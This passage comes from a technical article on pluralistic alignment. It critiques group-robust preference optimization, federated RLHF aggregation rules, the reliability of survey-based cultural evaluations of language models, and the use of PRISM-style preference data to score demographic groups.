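2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_\alpha N\ell/N_g)$, then rescale all the weights to add up to one.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that pair, using the new weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,\dfrac{N\alpha_g}{N_g}\,\nabla_\theta\ell$.

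$\eta_\alpha$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Large groups are sampled more often, and the factor $N/N_g$ offsets this. Before the rescaling, the logarithm of a group's weight therefore grows at each step by an average of $\eta_\alpha$ times the group's loss, whatever the group's size.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, and $\eta_\alpha$ is 0.01. After 100 steps the weights are about 60% and 40%. After 1,000 steps they would be 98% and 2% if the losses stayed the same. Usually, though, the extra weight reduces the first group's loss, which slows the shift. Because the weights depend on accumulated losses, a group that had a higher loss early in training keeps some extra weight even after its loss falls to the other group's level.

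The paper's description of the algorithm defines $\ell$ as $\log\sigma(\cdot)$, without the minus sign that the DPO loss has elsewhere in the paper. An implementation that followed this definition literally would reduce the weight of the groups that are doing worst.

Ramesh and colleagues also prove that the method converges. After $T$ steps, the expected worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The constant grows with $\sqrt{N/\min_g N_g}$, so one very small group weakens the guarantee for every group. The proof applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, but the algorithm as written returns the parameters from the last step. The proof also covers only the loss on the data already collected, not how well the model will do on new questions.

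The main restriction is that the loss must be convex in $\theta$, roughly meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Ramesh and colleagues show that this holds for log-linear models:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y')\big)}$$

The theorem applies only if the features $\phi(x,y)$ stay fixed, which in a language model means freezing every layer except the last. Ramesh and colleagues tuned all the layers in the survey experiment, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

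### The five-country experiment

The survey experiment with Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt began with "Opinion of people in" and the country's name, followed by the question, and the model had to answer with a letter. Ramesh and colleagues used 80% of the items for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. China had only about 31 test items, so one item changes the model's accuracy for China by about 3 percentage points.

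They first trained the model for one pass on each country's most popular answer. They then continued training in two ways on preference pairs in which that answer beats a random other option. The baseline was identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and the alternative was IPO with the group weights, called GR-IPO. The IPO loss is

$$\ell=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

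where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. DPO always rewards a larger gap $h$, which can push a model toward complete certainty. IPO aims for a fixed gap instead.

Averaged over five random seeds, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller difference in loss between the best and worst groups. In the paper's charts of these results, the worst-group loss axis is marked from 1,600 to 2,000 and the worst-group accuracy axis from 0.70 to 0.75, so the gain in accuracy is probably a few percentage points.

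The losses are in the thousands because of the settings. With $\beta=0.01$ the target gap is 50, and $h$ is 0 before this stage of training, so every pair starts with a loss of 2,500. If the charts use the loss as defined above, an average loss of 2,000 means an average gap of at least 5.3. A gap of 5.3 makes the winner's odds against the loser about 200 times higher than in the reference model, and a gap of 50 would make them about $5\times10^{21}$ times higher. Although the target is finite, a model that came anywhere near it would no longer show how opinion within a country is divided.

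The training pairs don't contain that information, because they reduce each country's answers to the most popular one. Suppose a country splits 40%, 35%, 20% and 5% over four options. A model that always gives the first option orders every pair correctly, for an accuracy of 100%. Its Jensen-Shannon similarity to the country's answers is only 0.37, while a model that gave each option 25% would score 0.73. So accuracy for the worst-off group can rise while the model's answers get further from the group's.

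The reported accuracy can also count a pair as correct when the tuned model still prefers the loser. A pair counts as correct when $h$ is positive, meaning that training has favoured the winner relative to the reference model. For example, $h$ is positive if the reference model gives the winner 10% and the loser 60%, and the tuned model gives them 20% and 50%. Ramesh and colleagues separately report how often the tuned model gives the winner the higher probability, and GR-IPO also did better on that measure for the worst group.

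Because the model is group-conditioned, the method required no compromise between countries. It spread one small model's training more evenly across five countries' majority opinions by giving more weight to the two worst-off groups, probably Egypt and Japan. Ramesh and colleagues point to the weakness of the base model to explain why these groups did worse, but their pairs may also have been harder, since a country with many close results gives the model less of a pattern to learn.

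GR-IPO and IPO also differed in more than their objectives. GR-IPO used twice the learning rate of IPO because the researchers tuned each method separately. They lowered GR-IPO's learning rate when the worst group's validation loss stopped improving, and IPO's when the average loss did. Plain IPO was the only baseline, so the experiment can't show whether the simpler importance sampling they tried on artificial groups would have done as well.

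### When aiming for the minimum lowers it

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) later uses the same survey data to train a single shared model. In its federated setting, each country in GlobalOpinionQA is a group that keeps its data to itself and sends only scores to a central server. The server's model, a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, answers a survey question by either giving a probability for each option or ranking the options. The model is prompted for what "a typical group" would choose, and the prompt never names a country. Each country scores the answer against its own opinions. The server then combines the scores into one reward and updates the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

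The study compares four ways of combining the scores: their average, their minimum, their maximum, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries with low scores so far. The minimum came last in the ranking task, although one would expect it to be best for the worst-off country.

| How the server combines scores | Average score over countries | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | **0.47** |
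| Adaptive | **0.61** | 0.45 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

These are Borda scores, which give credit for each position where the model's ranking agrees with the country's. With four options, the first position is worth 0.4, the second 0.3, the third 0.2 and the last 0.1. Training used the same score as the reward. The table shows no sign of the benefit expected from the minimum, but it doesn't prove that the minimum is harmful, because the differences in the last column are small and there are no error bars.

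In the results table from Srewa and colleagues, the adaptive rule has an average score of 0.61 and a minimum of 0.45, which is lower than the minimum of 0.47 from plain averaging. The text of their paper instead gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's minimum and says it is the highest here.

The minimum may have done badly because the server takes it over countries for each question separately, while the reported score first averages each country's results over all questions and then takes the minimum. Suppose there are two countries and two questions. Model 1 scores 1 with the first country and 0 with the second on one question, and the reverse on the other. Model 2 scores 0.2 with both countries on both questions. The minimum per question is 0 for Model 1 and 0.2 for Model 2, so training on the minimum would favor Model 2, even though both countries are worse off with it overall, averaging 0.2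 instead of 0.5.

The objective from Chakraborty and colleagues avoids this because it compares the groups' expected rewards. So the result is evidence against one way of implementing max-min training, but it provides little evidence about the max-min principle itself.

The probability task in the same study is harder to interpret. The paper defines two of the task's three rewards as distances, where lower is better, so the minimum would pick out the best-served country unless the code reverses the sign. One of these, the earth mover's distance, also depends on the order of the options. The paper's sample question, about Germany's influence in the EU, lists the options as "too much", "too little", "about the right amount" and "don't know", so "too much" is closer in position to "too little" than to "about the right amount".

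Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, developed the adaptive rule further and used Jensen-Shannon divergence for GlobalOpinionQA, keeping the earth mover's distance for OpinionQA. APPA keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's past scores and sets the weights by

$$\alpha_g=\frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/0.1\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big((1-h_{g'})/0.1\big)}$$

A group whose score is 0.1 behind another's gets about 2.7 times the other group's weight, and every group keeps some influence. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server goes back to a plain average.

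Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on three small models. The table gives the results on GlobalOpinionQA.

| | Probability task: average | Probability task: lowest country | Ranking task: average | Ranking task: lowest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.861 | 0.843 | 0.511 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.848 | 0.834 | 0.536 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.442 | 0.429 |

Taking the minimum gave a lower average and a lower minimum than APPA in all six cases. The researchers attribute this to the method discarding what all the other groups report, and say that training may stall once the worst group improves. Their explanation is compatible with the order-of-operations problem. Averaging each country's scores over a batch of questions before taking the minimum would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

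The ranking task with Llama-3.2-3B on OpinionQA was an exception. Taking the minimum gave the worst-off group a score of 0.294, against 0.285 with APPA, but lowered the average from 0.499 to 0.434. A max-min objective is meant to accept a lower average to help the worst-off group, though the gain of 0.009 for that group is small compared with the loss of 0.065 on average.

The paper's main claim is that APPA improves the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging. This is a relative improvement, taken from the most favourable comparison. The paper also reports a fairness index, $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. The index doesn't measure how high the scores are, and it changes little near its maximum of 1. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, the index is already 0.99.

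A chart of eight selected countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, India and the United States, shows Gemma-2-2B scoring between 0.88 and 0.89 with each of them after training with APPA. All eight scores are above the overall average of 0.861, so the chart does not identify the worst-off country, which has a score of 0.843.

Many countries have no survey answers for many of the questions, so in both federated studies Srewa and colleagues fill the gaps with predictions from PluralLLM, a small model trained on the survey data to predict each group's answers. They use these predictions for both the training rewards and the final scores. If PluralLLM makes countries look more alike than they are, a single shared model will appear to serve them all almost equally well, and the country whose opinions it predicts worst may not be the one with the lowest score.

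## Whether survey answers show what a group wants from a model

Suppose training moves a model's answers closer to those of the country it used to match worst. We can conclude that the model now serves people there better only if we assume three things: that the score reflects the model and not how researchers asked the questions, that people want a model whose answers match their opinions, and that the survey describes the group accurately. Researchers have tested the first assumption most thoroughly.

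### When the format matters more than the country

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines three properties a model must have for survey scores to reveal its cultural leanings.

- Stability: its answers stay about the same when researchers change the presentation of a question but not its meaning.
- Extrapolability: agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others.
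- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make the model answer from a particular culture's point of view.

They tested five models that were leading at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all five.

One test of whether models' answers are stable used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered, each with four ordered options. It reversed the order of the options and, separately, varied whether models replied with an option's number or its full text. These format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

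A shift of 0.10 in a model's average answer can change which country is worst off. Suppose people in country X average 0.40 on a question, people in country Y average 0.62, and the model averages 0.55. X is worst off because it is further from the model (0.15, against 0.07 for Y). If reversing the answer options lowers the model's average to 0.45 without any retraining, Y becomes the worst-off country (0.17, against 0.05 for X).

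Less direct questions did not solve the problem. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models to choose between 600 pairs. They varied four features of the task: whether the model rated the letters together or separately, how many points the scale had, which role the prompt gave the model, and whether it had to explain itself first. Across six cultural dimensions that makes 24 comparisons, and 13 of them showed a difference that was significant at the 1% level. (Asking for an explanation is arguably more than a change of format, but changing the number of points on the scale is not.)

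To test extrapolation, they used a 24-question survey that scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy. They grouped 65 countries into clusters using all six dimensions, grouped them again using fewer, and measured how well the results agreed. With few dimensions, agreement was close to chance. This was also true of the human data, so the low agreement is partly due to the countries themselves. Knowing that two countries have similar attitudes to hierarchy tells us little about whether they have similar attitudes to risk. The models' results are harder to interpret because each model answered for a different set of 13 countries, so differences between models could be mistaken for differences between countries.

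To test steerability, the researchers prompted the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people of different countries. The ratio fell to 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised on half the questions. So, on average, another country's real answers would be a better guide to what Nigerians think than the answers of a model prompted to respond as a Nigerian.

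The larger ratio is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.114. If 0.114 is the typical standard deviation on a single question, two countries usually differ by about 0.16. A model 6.14 times as far away would then be off by about 1.0, the full length of the scale. With the smaller ratio, it would be off by about 0.3, which is more believable.

Khan and colleagues also showed that the response format can easily create a finding. When they asked GPT-4o whose lives it valued more, on a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers seemed to favour some nationalities. When they added a neutral midpoint, it answered "no preference" in every comparison between the 11 countries.

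They accept that the three properties may hold in narrower settings, and they do not claim that survey evaluations are invalid. They tested general-purpose models, not models trained on survey answers. Training in one fixed format may well make a model's answers steadier in that format, which is a reason to test the model in other formats.

### Multiple choice and free text

Real users rarely give a model a list of options. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters using the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When the prompt did not insist on a choice, four of the ten models never picked an option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave language models the test used prompts written to force a choice.

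The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model give a clear opinion on each proposition in free text, for example in a blog post. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition, so the shift was not random noise. Offering a list of options seems to have made agreement more likely.

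Small changes in wording also reversed some of GPT-3.5's answers. Its answer on whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral changed from agreement to disagreement when it was asked for its "view" instead of its "thoughts". This kind of reversal occurred on 23 propositions in the multiple-choice format and still occurred on 13 in free text.

These models are old, and later studies have produced mixed results on what happens when researchers remove the options. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, summarizes several of them. In one study, correcting for the order and labelling of the options left the models' answers close to random. In another, cultural differences were stronger when models could answer freely, and in a third, answers in the two formats were fairly consistent.

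*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on the grounds that models lean in the same direction across many questionnaires. That may be enough to call a model left-leaning, but not to identify the group it matches worst, because the ranking of groups depends on the size of each difference as well as its direction.

How researchers extract an answer can matter just as much. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models. For a Mistral model that explained its reasoning before answering, the mean squared difference from Americans' answers was 0.022 when he sampled its responses repeatedly, which is within the range for pairs of Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). The difference rose to 0.188 when he had the model always take the most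 likely next word, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

The close match also hid a difference in how answers to different questions correlate. People who want religion to play a larger role in society may, for example, be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared the correlations between answers across a model's runs with the correlations across human respondents. On this measure, human populations are between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while the Mistral model was 1.62 away from Americans despite its good average fit. Scores that treat each question separately, including those from GlobalOpinionQA, can't measure this difference.

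### Sharing a group's opinions and serving its members

Even a perfectly stable match between a model's survey answers and a group's would show only that the model can reproduce the group's opinions. Someone who needs help with a tenancy agreement may not care about the model's answers on religion, and someone who asks for the best case against their own view needs a model that can express other views.

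When asked directly what they want from a model, people mention truthfulness more often than opinions like their own. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries answered a PRISM survey question about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness, with some wanting sources, some expert opinion, and some the inclusion of unpopular views. Some also objected to AI that is biased or that influences its users. Many distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which a survey score doesn't capture.

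This evidence is limited to short answers, about 40 words each, from English-speaking crowdworkers. The two people who sorted the answers into categories agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49).

People may also reward something other than what they say they want. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran two studies with about 200 participants each, in which people discussed policy or got feedback on their writing. Every participant used GPT-5.4-mini, but the model's instructions varied. In a separate test of factual questions with repeated pushback, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable version.

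Participants nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Neither of the two flattering versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. So neither a group's approval of a model nor a match between the model's opinions and the group's proves that the model serves the group well.

Training a model on survey answers may make it worse at what people ask for. Libovický cites a 2025 finding by Adilazuarda and colleagues that training on World Values Survey data can make a model treat different cultures as more alike and can weaken its factual knowledge. If that holds more widely, a model could match a group's survey answers more closely while becoming less truthful, and truthfulness is the quality PRISM respondents mentioned most.

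Survey scores are still useful as a check on representation. When a user asks what Danes think about abortion, or asks for the range of views on it, a good answer has to reflect the opinions people hold. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, test something close to this. They ask a model, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying several people on a topic and to report their responses. They then compare the share of imagined responses in favour with the share in the real population. In Google's Gemma models, better language skills were associated with a closer match to real opinion, but in OpenAI's models they generally were not. A developer who tested only whether a model writes good Danish could therefore miss that it misrepresents what Danes think.

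People also seem to think their survey answers reflect their values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two unlabelled charts of their own values, one based on their survey answers and one that a language model had inferred from their chats. Three quarters chose the survey chart as the better representation.

A low survey score is a good reason to look for places where a model misdescribes a group, but a high score doesn't show that the group's members get accurate and useful answers to their questions.

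### The people behind the label

Survey results are only estimates of a group's opinions. The World Values Survey aims for samples that represent each country's adults by gender, age, education and religion, though Rystrøm and colleagues note that some scholars doubt whether answers are comparable across countries. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, so countries answered in different years. A model that reflects a country's more recent opinions will lose points where they differ from the survey answers.

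Survey weights can change which opinion is attributed to a group. Suppose 21 respondents in a group agree with a statement and 19 disagree. If the survey reached too few of the kind of people who disagree, and each of them should count as 1.2 people, the weighted totals are 21 for agreement and 22.8 for disagreement, so most of the group now appears to disagree.

Researchers may also ask the model a different question from the one people answered. Libovický changed "your life" to "human life" so that models would be less likely to refuse. He machine-translated the questions into German and Czech, and native speakers corrected the translations, consulting the official versions. Khan and colleagues changed their questions about cultural dimensions from the second person to the third. These changes are reasonable, but they may account for some of the measured distance between a model and a group.

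Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, show how much can depend on the labels. They took the answers of 2,012 people in Singapore to 214 World Values Survey questions and sorted the people into 98 overlapping subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. The label for each question was the subgroup's most popular answer. They removed responses such as "don't know" and left out subgroups with fewer than 30 respondents. They then trained seven small open models to give these labels for 50 of the subgroups when prompted to respond as "a typical Singaporean" with the subgroup's attributes, and tested the models on the other 48.

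| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 42.7% | 45.6% | 2.5 to 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 68.5% | 16.2 to 18.0 |
| Sailor2-8B | 35.6% | 72.0% | 35.1 to 37.5 |
| Average of all seven | 45.0% | 62.4% | |

GPT-4.1 scored 57.4% without this training. Averaged over the seven models, the lowest accuracy among the 48 subgroups also rose, from 38.1% (Malays aged 35 to 44) to 55.2% (Malays aged 55 to 64).

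The 48 test subgroups combined attributes in ways the models had not seen in training, such as Chinese and Buddhist. But the questions and most of the respondents were also in the training data. For example, the training data included a subgroup of 525 Buddhists, and 517 of them make up the "Chinese Buddhist" test subgroup, so the two subgroups must have nearly identical labels.

On 49 of the 214 questions, every subgroup had the same most popular answer, so a model could improve a lot just by learning how Singaporeans in general answer. Scoring a model that always gives the national answer would show how much the subgroup labels added.

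The gains were much smaller when Tan and colleagues had the models explain their views in a conversational style. Another language model compared these responses with GPT-4.1's and judged which better matched the subgroup's values. On average, training raised the models' win rate by 2.2 points, compared with 17.4 points for accuracy on the numbered options. The prompt still listed the survey's options, which made the task easier than an ordinary conversation.

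Tan and colleagues also report that training narrowed the gap between subgroups in accuracy but widened it in the size of errors. The second result depends on their definition of the gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup errors divided by the highest. Among test subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, the average error ranged from 0.232 to 0.313 of the scale before training and from 0.145 to 0.215 afterwards. The difference fell from 0.081 to 0.070, but as a share of the highest error it rose from 26% to 33%. All of these subgroups, including the worst off, had smaller errors after training.

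### Whether the labels are stable

The narrow intervals in the table leave out the uncertainty in the labels. Tan and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the question-subgroup pairs 2,000 times while keeping every label fixed, which shows how the gain would vary with a different mix of pairs. This method treats the pairs as independent, although one respondent can belong to several subgroups and one question can appear with all 48. Resampling the 2,012 respondents and recalculating the labels each time would show how much the gain depends on who took the survey.

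They checked whether small subgroups have less reliable labels by calculating the margin between the most popular answer and the runner-up for 22,837 question-subgroup pairs (elsewhere the paper counts 20,877). The margin had practically no correlation with subgroup size (−0.007, p = 0.32). They take this as evidence that the differences between subgroups are not an artefact of small samples.

The check can't support that conclusion, because when small and large subgroups have equal margins, the small ones have much less stable labels. Suppose a population splits 55 to 45 between two answers. A random sample of 30 people will put the less popular answer first about 29% of the time, if we settle ties by a coin toss. A sample of 1,000 people will do so less than 0.1% of the time.

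Small samples also inflate the measured margins. If a population splits exactly evenly, samples of 30 will show an average margin of about 14 points, compared with about 2.5 points for samples of 1,000. Opinion in the small subgroups could therefore be more evenly divided than in the large ones, even if the measured margins are no smaller. This matters for the test set, where 32 of the 48 subgroups have fewer than 100 respondents.

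A more direct check would split each subgroup's respondents at random into two halves and count how often both halves have the same most popular answer. This would slightly understate how stable the labels are, since half a subgroup gives a noisier label than the whole. Unstable labels lower the score of even a perfect model, so without such a check, the subgroup with the lowest accuracy may score lowest just because it has few respondents.

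Using only the most popular answer can also make groups look further apart than they are. On a ten-point scale, the most popular answer might be 5 in one subgroup and 7 in another, even if the overall spread of answers is nearly the same. Tan and colleagues ranked 12 topics by how much the subgroups disagreed. Science and technology was the second most divisive topic when they compared only the most popular answers, but the tenth when they compared the full sets of answers.

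### Checks for a survey-based claim

Researchers who report that training helped the worst-off group can score the original and trained models again under different conditions. Four changes address the problems above.

- Reworded prompts: score both models on several paraphrases of each question. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, builds a benchmark from the World Values Survey that averages over such sets. The gain in the lowest score should be clearly larger than the variation between wordings. If a different group comes out worst with each wording, the claim should not name one.
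- Reordered options: reverse the options, swap numbers for full text, and add a neutral option where leaving it out would force a choice. If the gain appears only in the order that training used, the model may have learned where the right answer usually sits.
- Unseen topics: hold out a whole subject, such as religion, because a random split can put near-duplicates of the test questions in the training data. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model predicted people's missing answers well but did less well on questions that nobody had been asked.
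- Open-ended answers: ask for prose and don't show the options. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) points out that open questions bring out opinions missing from a fixed list and reduce the influence of how the choices are presented. Somebody then has to classify the text. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 for this, after checking it against human labels for 200 responses. Members of the group could also judge whether the answers were any use to them.

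Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their design in advance. Researchers who choose the wording, order and scoring rule after seeing the results can probably find a version in which the lowest score went up, because there are so many combinations.

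## Scoring groups with preference data that records who judged

Preference data reflect what people want from a model more directly than surveys do, because annotators judge the model's actual responses. To score groups separately, researchers need to know who made each judgement, but few public datasets record this. Several recent studies of groups have used PRISM, which does.

### What PRISM contains

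For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 of them then talked to language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

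The participant starts each conversation by writing a prompt. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answer, and the participant rates each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software records the slider position as a score from 1 to 100 but never shows the participant the number. The top-rated model then continues the conversation alone, giving two versions of each later reply, and the participant rates both. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses.

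The survey covers age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, level of English, country of birth and country of residence. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories by hand. Someone born in Mexico who lives in Canada could count towards either country, so anyone grouping participants by country has to state whether they used country of birth or residence.

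Most groups in PRISM are small. Kirk and colleagues set a minimum of 300 people each for the UK and US samples, which they matched to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited everyone else through 33 national studies. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) limited its other countries to those with more than 20 respondents and used seven: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tried to match its participants to the US adult population on seven attributes. From 1,394 people with usable judgements, the largest panel that met the quotas had 145 members.

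Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test whether it matters who gives the feedback. They simulated 100 people choosing one favourite model for everyone in the US sample. When all 100 were white, the average rating across the whole sample tended to be higher than when the 100 were representative, but non-white participants were worse off. They also found that even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting a participant's top rating when it appeared alongside other models.

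DICES and Community Alignment allow different comparisons. DICES contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and Kirk and colleagues note that it has several raters per conversation and gives their demographics. Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment in 2025. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) report in *MixDPO* that the dataset has 3,196 annotators, covers several languages, and uses prompts that bring out differences in values.

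| | Design | What it allows | What it makes difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Participants write their own prompts and rate up to four responses | Seeing what each group asks about and how it rates the answers | Separating a group's preferences from its choice of topics |
| DICES | Many people rate the same conversation for safety | Comparing groups on identical material | Learning which of two responses a group would prefer |
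| Community Alignment | Annotators in several languages compare responses to value-laden prompts | Comparing cultures on questions where values differ | Separating culture from language when groups read different text |

By contrast, the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic published in 2022 came from about 115 people, but the public version does not record who made each judgment, so nobody can calculate a worst-group score from it.

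### From ratings to a score for each group

A participant who scores four responses at 90, 70, 68 and 20 expresses six preferences, one for each possible pair. Researchers should compare scores only within a turn, because one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50. Sana and colleagues extracted 57,750 pairs from PRISM this way, or about 41 per person. Six pairs from four scores contain less information than six separate judgements, so a group's effective sample size is much smaller than its number of pairs.

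The gap between scores of 70 and 68 may just reflect imprecise rating, so researchers often set a threshold and treat smaller gaps as ties. Kirk and colleagues used a threshold of 5 points when they ranked models, while Sana and colleagues used 0, so even a one-point gap counted as a preference.

The threshold can affect some groups more than others. Suppose a second participant ranks the four responses in the same order but uses less of the scale, scoring them 74, 71, 70 and 67. With a threshold of 0, both participants supply six pairs. With a threshold of 5, the first supplies five and the second only one, which compares the best response with the worst. If people in one group tend to rate like the second participant, the threshold removes most of their data and leaves the easiest pairs, which could raise the group's accuracy without any change in the model. A threshold based on each person's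 own range of scores would reduce this problem. At the least, researchers should check whether the same group comes out worst under several thresholds.

A participant who supplies many pairs can also dominate a small group's score. Suppose one person in a group of ten supplies half the pairs. If the model orders 90% of that person's pairs correctly and 60% of everyone else's, its accuracy over all pairs is 75%. Averaging within each person and then across the group gives 63%, which better describes how the model does with a typical member.

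Before training, researchers should set aside all the data from some participants for testing. If they split the pairs at random instead, the training data might show that a participant prefers response A to B and B to C, while the test data contains the same participant's choice between A and C. The model can predict that choice without learning anything about the group. Other pairs from the same conversation also reveal that person's tastes. Oh and colleagues avoid this by dividing participants within each country, with 85% for training and 15% for testing. This leaves a very small test group. In a country with 25 participants, 15% is about four people, so another random split could easily produce a different worst-off country.

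The last step is to calculate each group's preference accuracy on the held-out pairs. Guessing would score 50%, so an accuracy of 52% is barely better than chance. High accuracy does not guarantee that a language model trained with the reward model will serve the group well, because the reward model only scores responses and the language model has to write them.

### Groups that ask different questions

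PRISM participants chose their own prompts, so a difference between two groups' scores may come from what each group asked about. Kirk and colleagues warn that, for example, men might ask more about aliens and GPT-4 might answer those questions poorly.

To test how far topics depend on identity, they grouped the opening prompts into 22 topics, which covered 70% of the prompts, and estimated how each demographic attribute changes the probability of raising a topic, controlling for conversation type. Of the estimated effects, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than those from the US.

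One group can score worse than another just because its members ask about different topics. Suppose a reward model correctly orders 80% of pairs about travel and 60% of pairs about abortion, regardless of the annotator's group. If 70% of group A's pairs and 30% of group B's are about travel, and the rest are about abortion, the model's overall accuracy is 74% for group A and 66% for group B.

| | Travel | Abortion | Own mix of topics | Equal mix of topics |
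|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 60% | 74% | 70% |
| Group B | 80% | 60% | 66% | 70% |

B appears to be 8 points worse off, although the model understands both groups equally well on either topic. The last column removes the difference by giving every group the same weights:

$$S_g^{\text{adj}}=\sum_t w_t\,S_{g,t}$$

Here $S_{g,t}$ is the model's accuracy for group $g$ on topic $t$, and $w_t$ is the topic's weight, which is the same for all groups.

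The unadjusted score is the right one for judging service, because people in group B get a less accurate model for the things they ask about. But the remedy would be better data on abortion, and giving extra weight to group B's judgements about travel would achieve nothing. The adjusted score is the better guide to whether the model misunderstands a group's preferences, though it isn't conclusive, because two groups can ask quite different questions about abortion.

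Comparing people who asked the same question helps separate group differences from differences in topic. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of almost identical prompts, including one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People within such clusters still preferred different responses, so topics can't explain all the disagreement. But fourteen people are too few to measure a difference between groups. Participants who asked the same question also didn't all see the same responses. If each person gets four of the 21 models at random, two people who type an identical prompt will have at least two models in common only about 15% of the time.

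The cleanest design shows everyone the same prompts and responses, as DICES does with its conversations, but researchers choose the material and may leave out what a group cares about most. A study could ask participants to rate a shared set first and then write prompts of their own. Ratings of the shared set would show whether groups prefer different responses, and the conversations they start themselves would show what they use a model for.

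### Responses that nobody offered

Participants can only compare the responses they are shown. In PRISM, they chose among at most four, all from models that were available in 2023 and had been told to keep responses to 50 words. If all four gave a secular answer to a religious participant's question, or all four refused to answer, the participant could only choose the least bad one.

Preference accuracy doesn't show whether a group disliked every response. Suppose a participant gives four responses scores of 30, 20, 15 and 5. A reward model that ranks them in that order is 100% accurate for this participant, who disliked all four. The original ratings offer a hint, so researchers could report each group's average score for its favourite response. A low average may mean that the models had nothing suitable for the group, or that the group rates strictly. Participants' written comments could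 help show which, since Kirk and colleagues asked after each conversation what an ideal one would have looked like.

The same limit applies to training. A model learns little about the best possible answer from a preference for the third-best over the fourth-best, so a group whose best answers are missing from the data will gain less from training on it.

### How often people agree with themselves

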